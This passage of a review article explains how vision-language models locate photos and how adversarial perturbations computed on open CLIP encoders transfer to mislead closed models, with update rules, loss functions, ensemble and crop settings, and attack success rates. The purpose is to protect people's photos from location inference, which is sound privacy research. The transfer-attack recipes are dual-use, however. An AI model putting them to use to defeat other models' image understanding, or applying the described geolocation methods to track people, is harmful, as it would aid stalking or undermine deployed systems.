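# Adversarial perturbations that make vision-language models misplace photographs and mistake landmarks

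## How a vision-language model works out where a photo was taken

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given an ordinary photo with no GPS data and the question "Where is it?", the stronger models often name the right city and sometimes the right street. Researchers call this task geolocation, which means finding where the photographer stood using only what is visible in the photo.

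An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model err while the picture looks almost the same to people. Since 2025, several research groups have used these perturbations to disrupt geolocation, usually to protect people who post photos. A person perturbs a photo before posting it, so that a stranger who later gives it to a vision-language model gets the wrong town or landmark.

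Systems that predate VLMs locate a photo either by searching a reference collection for the most similar image or by dividing the map into cells and training a classifier to pick one. Both methods need large geographic datasets, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *GeoShield*. VLMs do well without training for this task, and anyone with an account can use one.

Researchers worry most about stalking. Newspapers reported in 2019 that a stalker had found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka through a reflection in her eyes in a selfie, and Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, staged photos with revealing reflections to test whether models could do the same. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, cite a US Justice Department estimate that 2.7 million people aged 16 or over were stalked with technology in 2019. Ordinary photos can also be revealing, such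 as a picture of a morning coffee that shows where someone goes every day.

### Encoders, embeddings and CLIP

Inside a VLM, a visual encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the embedding, and a language model generates the answer from those numbers and the text of the question. Common encoders take images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a phone photo is several thousand pixels on each side. Current models therefore usually cut a large photo into tiles and encode each tile separately, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*. A street sign that would be unreadable in a shrunken copy of the photo can stay legible in its own tile.

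Images with similar content get similar embeddings. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The length of the lists drops out and only direction counts.

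CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, made this measure work between pictures and words. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. During training OpenAI adjusted both so that an image and its own caption got a high cosine similarity and an image with some other picture's caption got a low one. After that, one can test a picture against any phrase. Shi and colleagues did this when they wanted a set of photos without famous sights: they compared each photo's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a landmark" and threw out every photo that scored above 0.75. (Raw CLIP similarities between a picture and a fitting caption usually lie nearer 0.3, so their score is presumably a rescaled one.)

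CLIP represents an image as a list of numbers called an embedding, in which "landmark", "rainy" and "looks like Portugal" are all roughly directions. No entry in the list is reserved for location, so a change that disturbs geography tends to disturb other content as well. Most of the perturbations in this field start from CLIP because its weights are public, which lets anyone calculate how a change to each pixel moves the embedding. Outsiders cannot do that for GPT-5 or Gemini.

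### The chain of thought

An embedding names no street. Older VLMs go from the embeddings to an answer in one go. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and those written steps are the chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues formalise step $i$ as

$$r_i = h_i\big(\{c_j : j\in\mathcal{N}_i\},\ \{r_k\}_{k<i}\big),$$

where the $c_j$ are the visual clues that the step needs, the $r_k$ are the earlier steps, and $h_i$ stands for whatever the model does to produce the new step from the two. Each step thus depends on the picture and on everything the model has already written. In geolocation the steps usually run from large to small. Plants suggest a continent, the style of the buildings a country, a sign in the background a neighbourhood.

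Luo and colleagues had three people read the written reasoning behind answers from four reasoning models and mark whether it went from visual clues to a location. The readers said yes for 98% of the samples, but a written explanation need not be what produced the answer. Another of their experiments is better evidence of how much models rely on such reasoning. They took models that do not write it out by default and instructed them to go through the visual clues before giving an address. On the photos that GPT-4.1 had also located without this instruction, its average error fell from 41.55 km to 17.80 km, while its median error fell only from 7.25 km to 6.49 km. Writing out the steps seems mainly to have prevented large errors.

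Shi and colleagues turned the pattern into a fixed procedure, GeoTrace, which consists of two long prompts. The first instructs the model to list evidence without guessing a location. Each clue gets a type, a description and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the types range from script and shop signs to tree species, manhole covers and the colours of rubbish bins. The second prompt includes this list and instructs the model to narrow the location through five levels: country, state or province, city, neighbourhood, and street or building. The model may search the web, and it must commit to one hypothesis at each level before moving to the next. It must also identify any contradictory clues and decide which to trust. At the end it checks that its coordinates lie in the place it has named, and it is supposed to stop at a coarser level when the evidence runs out.

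One of their worked examples is a view over a shopping centre with festive lights. The first stage yields these clues:

- storefronts of Sephora (cosmetics) and Blue Nile (jewellery), with the sign of a third business, Pinstripes, faint in the distance;
- modern buildings of several storeys, with shops on the ground floor and flats above;
- black streetlights and illuminated bollards of the sort that upscale outdoor malls put up;
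- red kerbs that mark no-parking zones, and white markings for parking and crossings.

In the second stage, the model identifies the country as the United States from the architecture, road markings and retailers. It then infers Texas because the three businesses occur together in a modern outdoor centre. It chooses Austin as the city because a development there called Domain NORTHSIDE contains all three, and at street level it matches the layout to that development. The final answer gives latitude 30.4046, longitude −97.7224, and describes the viewpoint as an upper floor of a particular apartment block, looking south towards a named intersection.

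The step to Texas is odd because all three are chains, and a chain's name does not identify a state. The inference depends on one district containing all three, which is a city-level fact that a web search can confirm. The model seems to have identified the development before it wrote "Texas" and filled in the state afterwards. This is a guess from one printed example, but it is a reason not to assume that the model obtained the information in the order in which it wrote the steps.

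### Which clues do the work

None of the clues in the Austin photo is a tourist landmark. To see whether this is generally true, Shi and colleagues examined the reasoning that Gemini-3-Flash, a small and cheap Google model, had written under GeoTrace. They compared photos it had placed within 1 km of the true location with photos it had placed less precisely, within 200 km, and left out those it had misplaced.

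Among the precisely placed photos, signage appears in 69.2% of the reasoning traces. What Shi and colleagues call micro-infrastructure (bollards, hydrants, bus shelters and the like) appears in 65.7%, architecture in 55.9%, road infrastructure in 54.5%, and language or script in 32.9%. Among the coarsely placed photos, the general type of environment appears in 79.7% of traces, plants and climate in 75.4% each, and terrain in 48.3%. The researchers conclude that a model finds the right region from broad properties of a scene, which are hard to edit out, and the street from small distinctive details. They illustrate this with similar-looking scenes from Spokane in Washington State, Ocean Grove in New Jersey and Redwood City in California, which a road sign is enough to tell apart.

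These figures count the clues that a model mentions, which are not necessarily the ones it needed. They also leave out the misplaced photos, so they do not show how often a model went wrong even though the photo contained a legible sign.

A small experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to showing which clues cause a model's answer. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, a photo that it correctly placed at the Dushu Lake Christian Church in Suzhou, China. When they covered the church's stainless-steel cross with a digital overlay, the model could identify only the city, from the broad water and the skyline. They report the same effect in similar trials, but when a photo holds several good clues, hiding one may change nothing because the model can use the others. Altering only the most obvious clue may therefore not be enough to protect a photo.

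### Measuring a wrong answer

Researchers score guesses by measuring the distance between each photo's guessed and true coordinates, then calculating the share of photos whose error is under a threshold. The five customary thresholds are 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). A photo placed within 1 km counts as a hit at all five.

Country-level accuracy is the share of photos a model places within 750 km of their true location, which only approximates naming the right country. If a model places a Brussels photo in Berlin, about 650 km away, the guess counts as correct at country level. If it places a Seattle photo in San Diego, some 1,700 km away, the guess counts as wrong even though both cities are in the United States.

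The distance itself is the great-circle distance, the shortest path over the Earth's surface. For two points with latitudes $\phi_1,\phi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1,\lambda_2$, the standard haversine formula is

$$h=\sin^2\frac{\Delta\phi}{2}+\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2},\qquad d=2R\,\operatorname{atan2}\!\big(\sqrt{h},\sqrt{1-h}\big),$$

with $R\approx 6{,}371$ km. Liu and colleagues print it without the factor 2. Points on opposite sides of the globe show that the factor belongs there: $h$ is then 1, the atan2 term is $\pi/2$, and only $2R\cdot\pi/2=\pi R$, about 20,000 km, gives half the Earth's circumference. If their code had the same slip, every error in their results would be half its true size and their thresholds would in effect be twice as wide. This is unlikely. They report an average error of 7,564 km for GPT-4o on protected images. Doubled, that would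 be over 15,000 km, while guesses scattered at random over the globe miss by about 10,000 km on average. The missing 2 is almost certainly a misprint.

Luo and colleagues use another scale for their test set, DoxBench, which consists of 500 photos they took with iPhones in California. The photos include selfies, pictures of private homes and 46 "mirror" pictures in which the location shows mainly in a reflection. The researchers convert a model's answer to coordinates and check whether it falls in the right state, metropolitan area, US census tract or census block. A tract is roughly a neighbourhood, and a block corresponds to street level.

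Every DoxBench photo comes from California, so scores at the coarsest levels of both scales are not very informative. A model that always answered "California" would score 100% at state level. San Francisco and San Diego are about 740 km apart, so confusing them still counts as a country-level hit. DoxBench is informative at the level of neighbourhoods and streets, but the counts of correct answers there are small. When allowed three candidates, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the correct tract for 108 photos and the correct block for 42, so any percentage change in block-level hits represents a few dozen photos at most.

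Papers in this field repeatedly use two other collections. The Google Street View set of Liu and colleagues has 1,602 images from 1,563 cities in 88 countries. Im2GPS3k has about 3,000 geotagged pictures from Flickr and similar sources, many of them of landmarks. Both are worldwide, so the 750 km and 2,500 km thresholds are useful for measuring accuracy on them.

### How good the models are

The hardest of the worldwide tests, at least by design, is the one Shi and colleagues built for GeoTrace. It has 525 outdoor photos from six world regions. After screening with CLIP, they removed by hand any photos that still showed a famous sight or directly gave away the place. With GeoTrace's prompts, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photos within 1 km, 58.48% within 25 km and 94.86% within 2,500 km. Its median error was 9.24 km, but its mean error was 520.93 km because a few guesses were on the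 wrong continent. Each photo cost less than 20 US cents to process.

Shi and colleagues tested how much the prompts contribute by comparing GeoTrace with a plain question on GPT-5-mini. GeoTrace raised the share of photos placed within 1 km from 7.62% to 16.95%, and within 25 km from 39.24% to 48.38%, but made hardly any difference at 2,500 km. A plain question is already enough to identify the continent. The extra steps and searches help at shorter distances, where the privacy risk is.

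The table gives the percentage of unprotected photos that each model placed within each distance of their true location. The DoxBench rows come from the tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026).

| Photos | Model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Street View | Claude 3.5 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 27.5 | 57.8 | 78.1 | Liu and colleagues |
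| Google Street View | GPT-4.1 | 9.1 | 23.2 | 48.5 | 78.0 | 92.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Im2GPS3k | GPT-4.1 | 18.2 | 46.3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 87.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| 525 photos without famous landmarks | GPT-5-mini, plain question | 7.6 | 39.2 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 86.3 | Shi and colleagues |
| 525 photos without famous landmarks | GPT-5-mini, GeoTrace | 17.0 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 87.1 | Shi and colleagues |
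| DoxBench, subset | GPT-5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | *Hiding in Plain Sight* |
| DoxBench, subset | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | *Hiding in Plain Sight* |

The rows can't be used to rank the models because the photos differ so much. GPT-4.1 places twice as many Im2GPS3k pictures within 25 km as Street View pictures, yet it does worse on Im2GPS3k at 750 km and beyond. A plausible reason is that Flickr photos of well-known sights are easy to locate exactly, while Street View always shows a road, and it is easier to identify the country from a road than the town. The DoxBench rows go flat after 200 km because every location that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave was within 200 km of the truth. GPT-5 gave a usable location for 86.67% of the photos and Claude Opus 4.5 for 70.00%, the same percentages as in the last three columns. All the unprotected percentages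 are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a subset of a few dozen photos.

The models locate photos much more accurately than non-experts do. Luo and colleagues had 268 non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, locate the DoxBench photos with internet search allowed. They measured how often guesses fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 m), the distance within which California's privacy law treats location data as "precise". The non-experts got that close on 6.01% of the photos and GPT-5 on 17.40%. The median error was 37.22 km for the non-experts and 4.35 km for GPT-5, but GPT-5 answered only 78% of the time and may have skipped difficult pictures. The shares within 564 m are the fairer comparison because they count all photos.

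Tools such as web search also help. On another 50 Street View scenes from across the United States, o3 guessed within 564 m of the true location 16% of the time without tools and 34% of the time when it could use them.

Of Shi and colleagues' 525 photos, 479 come from datasets that were already public, and some may have been in the models' training data together with their coordinates, which would inflate these results. The results may also understate what is possible today, because every model named here came out before 2026, GeoTrace ran on two small ones, and stronger models are now available.

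### Perturbation, budget and black box

A provider can train its model to decline questions about location, but when Luo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason about the visual clues first, it gave a usable address for 73.8% of the photos it had at first left unanswered. Defenders therefore change the photo itself, either by visibly editing the clues or by adding an adversarial perturbation. GeoShift, a defence by Shi and colleagues, takes the first approach, for example by rewriting a shop sign.

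In symbols, the protector of a photo $I$ with true coordinates $G$ looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ d\big(f(I+\delta),\,G\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the model that names a location, $d$ is the great-circle distance, $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, each number can change by at most 8. These changes are small, but a photo of 640 by 640 pixels has more than 1.2 million such values, and the protector chooses all of them together.

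How a perturbation is chosen matters more than its size. As a control, Liu and colleagues also tested the models on images with random noise, and GPT-4o's country-level accuracy on Street View barely changed, from 73.4% to 73.2%. Perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 are standard in this field, but Liu and colleagues consider 16/255 too damaging to the image for people to accept.

To solve the formula directly, the protector would have to know how $f$ responds to each pixel, which nobody outside the company knows for a commercial model. Liu and colleagues assume a black-box setting, in which the protector has no access to the target model's architecture, parameters or training data and can use models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only through a paid interface. The protector must also alter the photo before posting it, without knowing which model a stranger will use on it. Researchers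 therefore compute the perturbation on an open model such as CLIP, called a surrogate, and hope that the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also works on models it was not made for.

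## How gradients from open models produce the perturbation

A computer finds the perturbation for each photo by repeating a short calculation a few hundred times, using a loss and a gradient. The loss is a number that measures how far the perturbation is from its intended effect, for instance how closely the embedding of the changed photo still resembles that of the original. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises or falls when that value increases slightly. For an open model such as CLIP, standard software computes the gradient by working backwards through the encoder from the embedding to the pixels.

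One round goes as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to the photo, scale the result to the encoders' input size and encode it with several open CLIP models.
2. Compute the loss from the embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move each pixel value by one small step, up or down, in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts here, and its size plays no part.
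5. Clip the result. A value that has strayed further from the original than the budget allows goes back to the limit, and a value below 0 or above 255 goes back into that range.

With $\alpha$ for the step size, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the clipping, the update in round $t$ is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_t))\big).$$

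For GeoShield, Liu and colleagues used three CLIP encoders and 200 rounds, with steps of 1/255 and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. Eight steps in the same direction reach that limit, so most of the 200 rounds revise earlier changes.

This procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which starts from the unchanged photo. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but usually starts from the photo with a little random noise added, within the budget.

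### Why tiny changes add up

A simplified encoder shows why 8 steps out of 255 can be enough. Suppose that one number in the embedding were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with the pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $s$ by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowering every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The total is

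$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\delta_i=\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

With three pixel values, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) on the change to each value, $s$ can rise by 0.031 × 3.5, or about 0.11. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so even if every weight has a magnitude of only 0.001, the magnitudes add up to about 150 and $s$ can rise by about 4.7.

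Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values. Here that shift is about 0.012, or 1/388 of the shift the chosen perturbation produces. This is probably why random noise left GPT-4o's country-level accuracy almost unchanged.

In the simplified encoder, the gradient is the list of weights, and one large step in the direction of its sign gives the best possible perturbation. Real encoders are nonlinear, so the effect of changing a pixel depends on the rest of the image, and a gradient is reliable only near the image where it was computed. The attack therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

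### Away from the original or towards another photo

An untargeted loss rewards any change of embedding. For encoders $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and a photo $x$ it can be

$$L_{\text{untargeted}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x)\big),$$

and lowering it drives the photo's embedding away from where it started. A targeted loss names a destination, the embedding of some other photo $x_t$:

$$L_{\text{targeted}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x_t)\big).$$

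To protect a picture taken in Lisbon, $x_t$ might be a street in Helsinki.

The two formulas look alike, and it is easy to get a sign wrong. *RedPhys* (2026), which describes a platform for test attacks on the models behind robots and agents, gives an update that adds the gradient, but defines the loss for one of the targeted attacks as minus the similarity to the target. Following both as printed would push the photo away from its target.

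The gradient of the untargeted loss is zero at the unchanged photo, because the photo's cosine similarity with itself is 1, the maximum. I-FGSM would therefore have no direction for its first step. PGD avoids this by adding random noise to the photo before the first step. Comparing a crop of the photo with the whole photo also solves the problem.

Targeted perturbations are harder to transfer to another model than untargeted ones. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that a targeted perturbation has to have the same meaning across models with different encoders, while an untargeted one only has to cause some error. Any such error is enough for someone who wants to hide a location, so Zhang and colleagues chose an untargeted loss for their defence, ReasonBreak.

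An untargeted loss also has a weakness, because it has no geographic term. The embedding can move a long way because the model no longer recognises a parked car, even though the model can still infer Portugal from the tiled pavement.

### Why a perturbation made on CLIP works on closed models

An attacker can target a closed model without a surrogate by sending it many slightly different versions of a picture and estimating the gradient from its answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, note that this requires a lot of computation. It also suits photo protection poorly, because the protector does not know which model to query.

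Perturbations can transfer between VLMs because the models encode images in similar ways. Jia and colleagues explain that many VLMs use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP and may therefore inherit its weaknesses. Companies rarely disclose which encoder their closed models use, but a perturbation can transfer to an encoder other than CLIP if that encoder represents images similarly.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured this similarity on 1,000 captioned pictures, comparing the last five layers of two CLIP models with those of two VLMs, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same pictures relative to one another and works even if the models' embeddings have different lengths. Some pairs of layers shortly before the end were more alike than the two final layers. This matters because most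 attacks use only CLIP's final layer. Both VLMs are open models, though, and LLaVA-v1.6 contains a CLIP encoder. The evidence for closed models is indirect and consists mainly of the attacks' success.

Extra reasoning does little to repair a corrupted embedding. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1, a reasoning model, and on 95% with GPT-4o. They suggest that the reasoning happens only in text, and that the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model have similar vision components. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, the success rate of their own attack rose from 64% to 70%. In these tests, the model had to describe a picture. Geolocation may differ, because a model that looks for more clues may find one that the perturbation has not corrupted.

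### Several encoders and random crops

A perturbation computed on a single encoder tends to exploit quirks that other encoders do not share. Researchers therefore average the loss or the gradient over several encoders, called an ensemble, to favor the directions on which they agree. Li and colleagues used three CLIP models, which divide a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. In their images of the resulting noise, the encoders with small squares contribute fine detail and the one with large squares contributes overall shape. Without the ensemble, the attack's success fell by about 40%. Liu and colleagues used the same three encoders for GeoShield, and Zhang and colleagues used four CLIP models.

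Random cropping mattered even more. In every round, Li and colleagues cut out a random piece covering between half and all of the picture, enlarged it to the full input size and computed the gradient on it. Each detail of the noise lands in a different place and at a different size each time, so only patterns that work in many positions build up. This plausibly also helps with closed models, because they resize and tile photos in ways outsiders do not know.

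Li and colleagues also compared cropping with matching the whole picture to the whole target. Without cropping, the perturbation reached the highest similarity on the CLIP models but the lowest success on the commercial ones. A very good score on the surrogates can therefore mean that the perturbation has overfitted to them. Shifting or rotating the picture worked about as well as cropping, and randomly altering the colours worked much worse.

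In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from two successive crops point in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops share most of their pixels. With the target held fixed, the similarity of the gradients dropped below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the area that the two crops cover together. The researchers attribute this to the encoder's fixed grid of squares, since a small shift changes the content of every square. As a result, the steps taken in successive rounds of the loop barely reinforce each other.

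Their remedy is to average the gradients of $K$ crops before each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of different crops have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\Big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Averaging over ten crops cuts the variance to a tenth if the crops' errors are unrelated, but errors they share do not average away. In practice, ten crops per round, together with the method's other changes, raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to around 0.2. This is still low, but the attack succeeded much more often.

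### The general attacks, from 2023 to 2026

The papers on geolocation compare their methods with other researchers' attacks, which were designed to make a VLM describe the wrong picture. In a typical test, the model captions both the perturbed picture and the target, and a language model scores how similar the two captions are. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the score exceeded 0.3. The GPT-4o success rates below come from their test, which used a budget of 16/255 for attacks with a fixed budget.

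AttackVLM (2023) introduced CLIP as a surrogate for targeted attacks on VLMs. It found that perturbations transfer better when they match a photo to another photo than when they match it to a sentence. It succeeded on 2% of pictures. SSA-CWA, also from 2023, added an ensemble of surrogates, searched for perturbations that keep working when the surrogate changes slightly, and varied the picture's frequencies from round to round. Its success rate was 22% on Google's Bard but 9% on GPT-4o.

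AdvDiffVLM (2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the change and hides it in visually unimportant parts of the picture. It reached 2%. AnyAttack (October 2024) replaces the loop with a trained network that turns a target picture into noise. It reached 42%, though Li and colleagues describe its noise as template-like and easy to notice. Their own method, M-Attack (March 2025), uses the plain gradient-sign loop with random crops and three CLIP encoders, and it reached 95%.

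When the older attacks failed, the noise was spread almost evenly and contained no recognisable shapes. GPT-4o often described these pictures with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", as it did in 21% of SSA-CWA's failures. A vague description may be acceptable to someone who wants to hide a location, so the success rates understate how useful these attacks are for that purpose, though by an unknown amount.

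M-Attack's 95% success rate did not hold on every model, dropping to 29% on Claude 3.5. A series of successors followed in 2025 and 2026. Nie and colleagues tested several of them, together with their own O-Attack, on GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They counted an attack as successful only if the captions scored above 0.5, so their figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives the average success rate over the six models, in per cent.

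| Attack | Date | Main change | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | March 2025 | random crops, three CLIP encoders | 39.7 | 12.2 |
| FOA-Attack | May 2025 | matches parts of the picture as well as the whole | 46.2 | 14.7 |
| M-Attack-V2 | February 2026 | averages the gradients of several crops | 69.2 | 33.2 |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | adds encoders with other kinds of training | 69.7 | 34.3 |
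| O-Attack | September 2026 | matches several late layers, and captions too | 81.4 | 47.7 |

O-Attack uses the same three CLIP models as M-Attack, while MPCAttack uses five encoders. How well the surrogates are used apparently matters more than how many there are. Researchers keep refining these attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start with a coarse version of the target and sharpen it in three stages. Jia and colleagues vary the brightness and white balance of the picture in each round.

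Newer VLMs are not clearly harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 40% for M-Attack and 60% for M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 85% and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The geolocation papers do not compare their methods with these successors. Liu and colleagues compared GeoShield with AdvDiffVLM, AnyAttack, SSA-CWA and M-Attack, and Zhang and colleagues compared ReasonBreak with AnyAttack and M-Attack. Zhang and colleagues ran M-Attack with different surrogates and for 50 steps instead of the original 300. Li and colleagues found that 200 extra steps improved M-Attack's results on Gemini and Claude by about 10%, so the comparison probably favors ReasonBreak somewhat.

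### Why the general attacks suit geolocation badly

Liu and colleagues argue that a new attack is needed because the general attacks pursue the wrong objective, compute the noise at too low a resolution, and need too large a budget.

They argue that a general attack has the wrong objective, because it tries to make the model describe the wrong thing rather than name the wrong place. It does not focus on the parts of a photo that reveal where it was taken, and it damages the description. In their example, the model located a street corner in Recife, Brazil, to within about 3 km. After M-Attack, it gave coordinates in Beirut. This protected the location, but the model also described the scene as an abstract overlap of several images, which would be of little use to software that sorts or recommends photos.

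They go further and call targeted attacks "fundamentally incompatible" with protecting a location, which their experiment does not show. Their formula takes the target photo from a geographically distant place. In the tests, however, they drew the baselines' targets at random from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so a target might be a cat or a plate of food. An embedding of a plate of food contains little information about location. A street scene from another continent would have been a fairer target.

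Targeted perturbations also disrupt answers they weren't designed to change. When Nie and colleagues asked the six models questions about perturbed pictures at a budget of 16/255, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean pictures to 29.3% with M-Attack and 16.1% with O-Attack. M-Attack also cut GPT-4o's country-level accuracy on Street View from 73.4% to 48.7%, even with MSCOCO targets and half that budget. When Liu and colleagues turned SSA-CWA and M-Attack into untargeted attacks, M-Attack gave better protection than SSA-CWA but less than GeoShield. They suspect that pushing the embedding away from the original accidentally suppresses some of its geographic content.

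The resolution problem is more serious. Most attacks compute noise for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, because the CLIP encoders take pictures of that size. Li and colleagues shrank their test pictures to this size before attacking them, and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) did the same. The protector has to stretch such noise to fit a real photo. On a phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, each noise value then covers about 240 pixels.

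Stretching the noise makes it less effective because current VLMs cut large photos into tiles instead of shrinking the whole photo back to 224 by 224 pixels, which would roughly restore the noise. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels from the phone photo contains a patch of noise only about 12 values wide and 17 high, enlarged into smooth blobs that no surrogate processed during the computation. The protector has chosen only 150,528 numbers for a photo with more than 36 million pixel values, so within one blob all the values of a colour go up or down together. Where the simplified encoder's weights change sign from pixel to pixel, the contributions of these values cancel, much as they do with random noise.

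The measurements fit this explanation. When Liu and colleagues raised the size of the photos from 224 to 640 pixels, the general attacks protected them much less, with the largest drop for M-Attack, while GeoShield's protection held steady. GeoShield computes part of its loss on crops of the full-size photo, and ReasonBreak makes separate noise for each of up to 64 blocks. A 640-pixel photo is still small for a phone.

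Judging by the simplified encoder, halving the budget $\epsilon$ halves the largest possible shift in the embedding, but the attack's success rate can fall by more than half. Li and colleagues report that M-Attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 was 29% at 16/255, 5% at 8/255 and 1% at 4/255. On GPT-4o it fell more slowly, from 95% to 82% and then 26%. The perturbation has to move the embedding far enough to change the answer, and a model that is hard to attack at 16/255 leaves no room for a smaller shift.

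This objection is weaker now than in 2025, because O-Attack at 8/255 does better than M-Attack at 16/255 in the table above. But these rates describe captions of small pictures, so they do not show how well a 2026 attack would mislead a model about where a large photo was taken. A direct test would run O-Attack at 8/255 with street scenes from other continents as targets, and add GeoShield's full-size crops. The code for both methods is public.

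## Separating geographic features from the rest of the image: GeoShield

Neither an untargeted nor a targeted loss singles out geographic features. GeoShield, which Liu and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, tries to do so. It estimates which part of a photo's embedding encodes the location, then perturbs the photo to move its embedding away from that part while trying to preserve the rest.

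The example that introduces the method is a photo of a street in Setagaya, a ward of Tokyo. The model places the unprotected photo in Japan because of a tiled facade, the guardrails, the pavement and a sign with the phone code "03". With the perturbation added, the model's answer still mentions a tiled facade and the pavement, but it likens them to Singapore's and omits the phone code.

### A description that leaves out the place

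Liu and colleagues assume that a photo's embedding is the sum of two parts,

$$z = z_{\text{geo}} + z_{\text{non-geo}},$$

one for geography and one for everything else. Nobody can read off the two parts directly, so the first module estimates the second one with words. A helper model, GPT-4o in their tests, receives the photo and an instruction to describe it in detail without place names, landmarks or anything else that identifies a city or country. For one city scene it mentioned modern buildings, trees, a tram track and a tower.

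CLIP's text encoder $g_i$ turns this description $T$ into an embedding, which serves as the non-geographic part. The module subtracts it from the embedding that the matching image encoder $f_i$ gives for the photo $x$:

$$z_{\text{geo},i} \approx f_i(x) - g_i(T).$$

If the embedding of a photo from Lisbon really were "a street with a tram" plus "Lisbon", subtracting the first would leave the second.

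This step has two practical drawbacks. CLIP's text encoders read at most 77 tokens, about 50 to 60 words, and ignore the end of a longer description. The helper also sees the unprotected photo, so using GPT-4o for this step reveals the location to OpenAI. Running an open model on the user's own computer would avoid that.

### Boxes around telling objects

In the second module, the helper lists things in the photo that might reveal the place. For the same city scene, it listed "TV Tower", "Street Signs" and "European Architecture". GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from written descriptions, uses these phrases to draw a box around each object. The image encoders then turn the content of box $k$ into its own embedding, $B_i^k$. Liu and colleagues added this step because reasoning models such as o3 examine separate regions of a photo before they name a place.

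The boxes only supply embeddings for the photo's embedding to move away from. They do not determine where the noise goes, and every pixel has the same budget. In *GeoCloak*, a later protection method, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe GeoShield as concentrating its perturbation on revealing regions, but GeoShield's loss has no term that does this.

In the example, the helper included the tower in the supposedly non-geographic description and also named it as a clue, so one part of the loss pulls the photo towards "a tower" while another pushes it away from the picture of that tower. A tram track is also a geographic clue, since most towns have no trams. The instruction to leave out geography removes names, but it can't remove every object that hints at a place.

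### Crops of the whole photo and patches at full size

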